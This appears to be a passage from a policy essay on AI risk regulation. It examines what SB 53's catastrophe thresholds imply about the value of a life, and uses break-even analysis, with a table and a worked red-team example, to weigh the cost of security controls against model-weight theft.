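The legislature chose two round numbers to mark which risks developers must plan for, not to price a death, and that purpose didn't require them to be equal in value. The law also counts serious injuries in the same way as deaths, so dividing one number by the other would price a serious injury at $20 million too, whereas HSE's 2003 list values even a permanent injury at less than a sixth of a death. New York's change from 100 people to 50 would have doubled the implied price of a death from $10 million to $20 million,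 without any new evidence about what people would pay to stay alive. OpenAI's wording is too loose to give a price. Depending on how many thousands of people and how many hundreds of billions of dollars OpenAI means, the figure could be anywhere from about $20 million to $450 million.

A threshold also treats all incidents on the same side of it alike. Under SB 53, an incident that kills 60 people and one that kills 60,000 both count as catastrophic, and one that kills 40 does not, but a valuation has to distinguish between all three. Crossing the threshold does not oblige a developer to spend any particular sum either. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises developers for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, not for missing a shared standard.

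Anterola and colleagues also work backwards, using the $1 billion as a rough yardstick. They estimate that to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce criminals' access to a public model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of what it would be with open public access. The figure runs from 0.7% to 7.4% across the range for the cost of computer crime. They warn that this compares a yearly total with a legal threshold for single incidents. Most of their total consists of phishing and fraud, and no single one of those crimes would come near the threshold.

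### Does the guess just move to the probability?

A sceptic can object that break-even analysis hides the hard part. The analyst no longer has to guess the harm from a theft, but the answer now depends on how much a control reduces the chance of theft, and nobody has a record of frontier weight thefts from which to measure that. For a control costing $1 billion a year, the break-even value varies enormously with the fall in probability:

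| Fall in the yearly chance of theft | Break-even value with a factor of 10 | Break-even value with a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| 1 point | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 2 points | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| 4 points | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

The answer depends largely on which row is chosen, and an optimistic security team could choose the last row while a reluctant finance department could choose the first.

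The objection is correct about how much the fall in probability matters, but it matters just as much when an analyst estimates the harm directly, because the benefit is the harm multiplied by the fall in probability. Break-even analysis requires the same estimate of that fall, but no estimate of the harm.

The remaining guess, how much a control lowers the chance of theft, is also easier to improve. The harm from a theft depends on what strangers do with the copy, while the effect of a control depends partly on the developer's own systems, which the developer can test. Suppose it hires skilled attackers, who reach the weights in ten of 20 attempts before the control is in place and in six of 20 afterwards. If intelligence agencies expect one serious attempt every ten years, the yearly chance of theft falls from 5% to 3%. Twenty attempts are too few to be confident of the difference, the agencies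 may be wrong about how often attackers will try, and real attackers may be better than hired ones. But the developer can improve its estimate by running more tests, which it can't do for the harm from a theft.

A break-even value does more to settle whether a control is worth buying when it falls outside the range of harm estimates. In the worked example, the estimates of misuse run from about $0.4 billion per theft, with the low baseline and no simple crimes, to $13.6 billion with the high baseline. The break-even value of $5 billion lies within that range, so the two sides still have to argue about the harm. If the same control cost $50 million a year, the break-even value would be $250 million, below every estimate, and the developer would have to buy the control whichever estimate was right. If it cost $5 billion a year, the break-even value would be $25 billion, above every estimate,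 and a regulator who wanted the control would have to justify it by the lost lead or the risk of catastrophe.
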